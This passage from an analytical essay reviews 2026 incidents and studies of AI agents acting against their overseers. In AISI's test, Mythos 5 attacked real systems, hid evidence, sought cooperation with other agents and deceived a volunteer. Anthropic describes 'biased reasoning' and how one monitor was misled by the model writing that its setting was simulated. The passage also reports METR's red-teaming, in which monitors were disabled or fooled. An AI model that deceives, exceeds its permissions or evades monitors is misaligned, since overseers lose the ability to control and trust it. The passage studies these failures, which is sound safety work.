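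One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. It also left accounts and materials that later agents found and used. Carlsmith worries about many AI systems acting together, which would require them to find one another. These agents did so without anyone arranging it, although the help was crude.

AISI's first analysis gave mixed evidence on whether Mythos 5 knew that its targets were real, so AISI replayed the scenario with changes and published the results in October in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. Telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks, even though the model often said, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful. A tester who had only asked Mythos 5 about right and wrong would therefore have misjudged how it would act. Newer Claude models attacked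 less often in the replay, but they also said more often that they were being tested. This makes their lower attack rate hard to interpret, as the example of the imaginary model and its successor shows.

Anthropic published its own study the same month, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), and called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". It had judged some earlier incidents less harshly. In July it had disclosed three cases in which Claude models got into real companies' systems during security tests, and it later found a fourth. The models were told they had no internet access, but a mistake had left the connection open. Anthropic at first described these cases as closer to operational failures, because the models had written that they thought everything was simulated.

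After more analysis, Anthropic withdrew that explanation. Its researchers reran Mythos 5 from points in the transcript, changing the evidence it saw. Stronger hints that the setting was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Separate copies of the model, shown the same evidence without the task history, were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real. Anthropic calls this "biased reasoning", meaning that a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. The company admitted that it should not have made strong claims about the model's beliefs based on the model's own statements.

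Anthropic also simulated the incident. Mythos 5 was willing to do something severely harmful about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the setting was simulated, so the result doesn't show what they would have done in a real one.

The misconduct in AISI's test looks more strategic than in Anthropic's four cases, because AISI found attempts to hide evidence and to work with other agents, and Anthropic found neither. METR collected other examples in *Documented AI Agent Incidents* for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The collection covers 44 incidents in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. In 25, the agent both went beyond what it was allowed to do and deceived somebody about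 it. That share isn't the rate of deception among agents in general, because people are more likely to report a striking incident than a dull one, and a well-hidden one would not be on the list.

### Whether the safeguards would hold

Safeguards are the easiest of the three to test directly, because a person can attack them. A METR researcher spent weeks at Anthropic playing a misbehaving AI and trying to get past the software that monitors the company's agents. According to METR (2026), the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, but monitors that could also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming would have raised the alarm almost immediately. METR concluded that it would be very hard for current models to do the same, because they do much of their planning in writing that a monitor can see.

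This is reassuring as long as a dangerous plan has to pass through readable text, but a model that could work out more of the plan inside the neural network would leave less to read. Written reasoning can also mislead a monitor. Anthropic tried its new monitors on transcripts of its own incidents. Those that can block actions in real time caught the behaviour reliably, but another kind, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards to look for sabotage and recklessness, missed the Mythos 5 case. It treated the setting as simulated because the model had repeatedly written that it was.

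AISI's incident shows that a safeguard can work and still leave little room for error. The unsanctioned actions began on 25 July, and general security monitoring detected unusual traffic on the 28th. AISI then stopped every run within an hour. For the roughly three days before that, a volunteer's suspicion of a stranger's code was the main thing keeping the agent from its goal. AISI writes that the margin was narrow in several cases and depended on people being vigilant, not on a technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent.

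A safeguard that everybody counts on is sometimes missing. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic disclosed in its August risk report that one of its filters against chemical and biological misuse had a gap that the company didn't notice for eleven months. An AI attempting a takeover would face only the safeguards that were working that day, so a forecaster who takes a company's list of countermeasures at face value will tend to place the closing threshold too high.

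### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's 186-page August report, which covers February to July 2026, is the most detailed public attempt to put all this evidence together. In it, the company raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". Anthropic argues that the models probably lack strong hidden abilities, that the misalignment it knows about would probably do little harm, and that severe misalignment it doesn't know about, present in everything a model does, is very unlikely. It claims only that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if a model is misaligned in that way.

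METR reviewed this argument in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relatively lightweight because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it but did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

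METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk being low, mostly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of safeguards or alignment training. Jurkovic and colleagues called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected the risk if it had been higher. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

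In July 2026, METR thought the window was open because the best AI was still not very capable. This is the only reason that progress in AI removes automatically. Good safeguards might keep working for a while as models improve, and a well-aligned model might stay well aligned, but limited ability protects people only until somebody trains a better model, and AI companies keep training better models. If time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, they became about two and a half times as long between mid-July and early December, so METR's judgement may already be out of date.

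Nobody has measured how far the July models were from the closing threshold, so it is unclear how quickly METR's verdict of "low" will go out of date. At the present pace, the window would close around the spring of 2028 if the models were six doublings short, and in early 2027 if they were two short. METR would have reached the same verdict in either case. Cotra thinks it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even a few months ahead.

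A risk rating can therefore stay the same until shortly before the window closes. The reasons behind the rating are more informative. If a later review found the risk low because monitors had caught every planted attack, or because auditors understood the model's goals, that reason might still hold for the next model. It would be a bad sign if the rating still depended on the model's limited ability.

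### Two ways to read the warnings

The incidents of 2026 can be taken as a sign that things are going roughly as they should. AI systems misbehaved in public, which gave people a chance to respond, and no one has found lasting harm in the AISI case. An earlier section described how weak agents might cause accidents well before strong ones can take over, and what happened in July looks like one of those accidents. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute blames human choices more than the machines. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she told Stokel-Walker, in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*. If she is right, much of the remedy is ordinary engineering, such as cutting off internet access and writing better instructions.

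People have also responded. AISI is restricting internet access in its tests and adding live monitoring. Anthropic has written new tests based on its incidents, including a task with no permitted solution. Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have both reported slowing reinforcement learning to improve safety, which risks letting competitors get ahead.

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, draws a darker conclusion from the same events. Several developers' models have pursued tasks in ways that nobody authorised, and he points out that the companies have a financial incentive worth billions of dollars to prevent this but "still can't do it". Customers don't want an agent that cheats. If developers can't remove a fault that costs them sales, is easy to notice and appears in models too weak to do much damage, they seem unlikely to remove one that a more capable model is hiding.

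Anthropic's account of its own cases gives this view some support. The company's audits before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. Its researchers could not find a single root cause of the biased reasoning, though they found that more alignment training reduced it. They also expect monitoring and the removal of reward hacking to get harder as models advance.

The two views are compatible, because one concerns the summer of 2026 and the other a later date. It seems fairly clear that the window was open in July. Mythos 5 tried to deceive a volunteer and failed, and people shut it down within an hour of noticing. But if METR is right that the models' limits were the main reason they did no harm, that outcome is little evidence that people are getting better at control. Safety that depends on those limits could end as the models become more capable.

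*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) suggests that the disagreement is over whether Anthropic's methods can solve the problems. People who think the problems are hard but solvable with those methods will see some poor operations that the company can fix, while people who think the problems go well beyond those methods will see fixes that don't address the cause.

The case for the hopeful view would be much stronger if misconduct fell in ordinary use, where a model has less reason to suspect a test. Anthropic has shown that transcripts can be searched on a large scale. It screened about 481 million for signs of internet access and had Claude review 9.2 million of them, though most came from training and testing. The case would also be stronger if misconduct fell in situations that developers had not trained against, or if audits before release began to predict the failures that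 appeared afterwards. Any of these changes would be more persuasive if it lasted through several doublings of the time horizon.

Hobbhahn's view would become more plausible if models that passed the tests written after July then did something equally serious in a new way. It would also be a bad sign if misconduct became rarer but better concealed, with a growing share of incidents involving a cover-up. Slow repairs would be another bad sign. Anthropic's assessment of the AISI incident appeared 87 days after AISI discovered it, about four-fifths of the current doubling time. If explaining each failure takes about as long as building the next generation of models, developers will always have replaced a model by the time they understand its failure.

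A long period without incidents might mean that models have improved, or that they have learned to misbehave only when they wouldn't be caught. Developers could tell the difference by secretly training some models to misbehave and asking auditors to find them. Anthropic's risk report already uses the company's experience with adversarially designed training to argue that severe, unknown misalignment is "somewhat unlikely". A lack of incidents would be reassuring if auditors kept finding the planted models, even ones as capable as the best in use, but if auditors missed them, it would be no guide to how much of the window was left.
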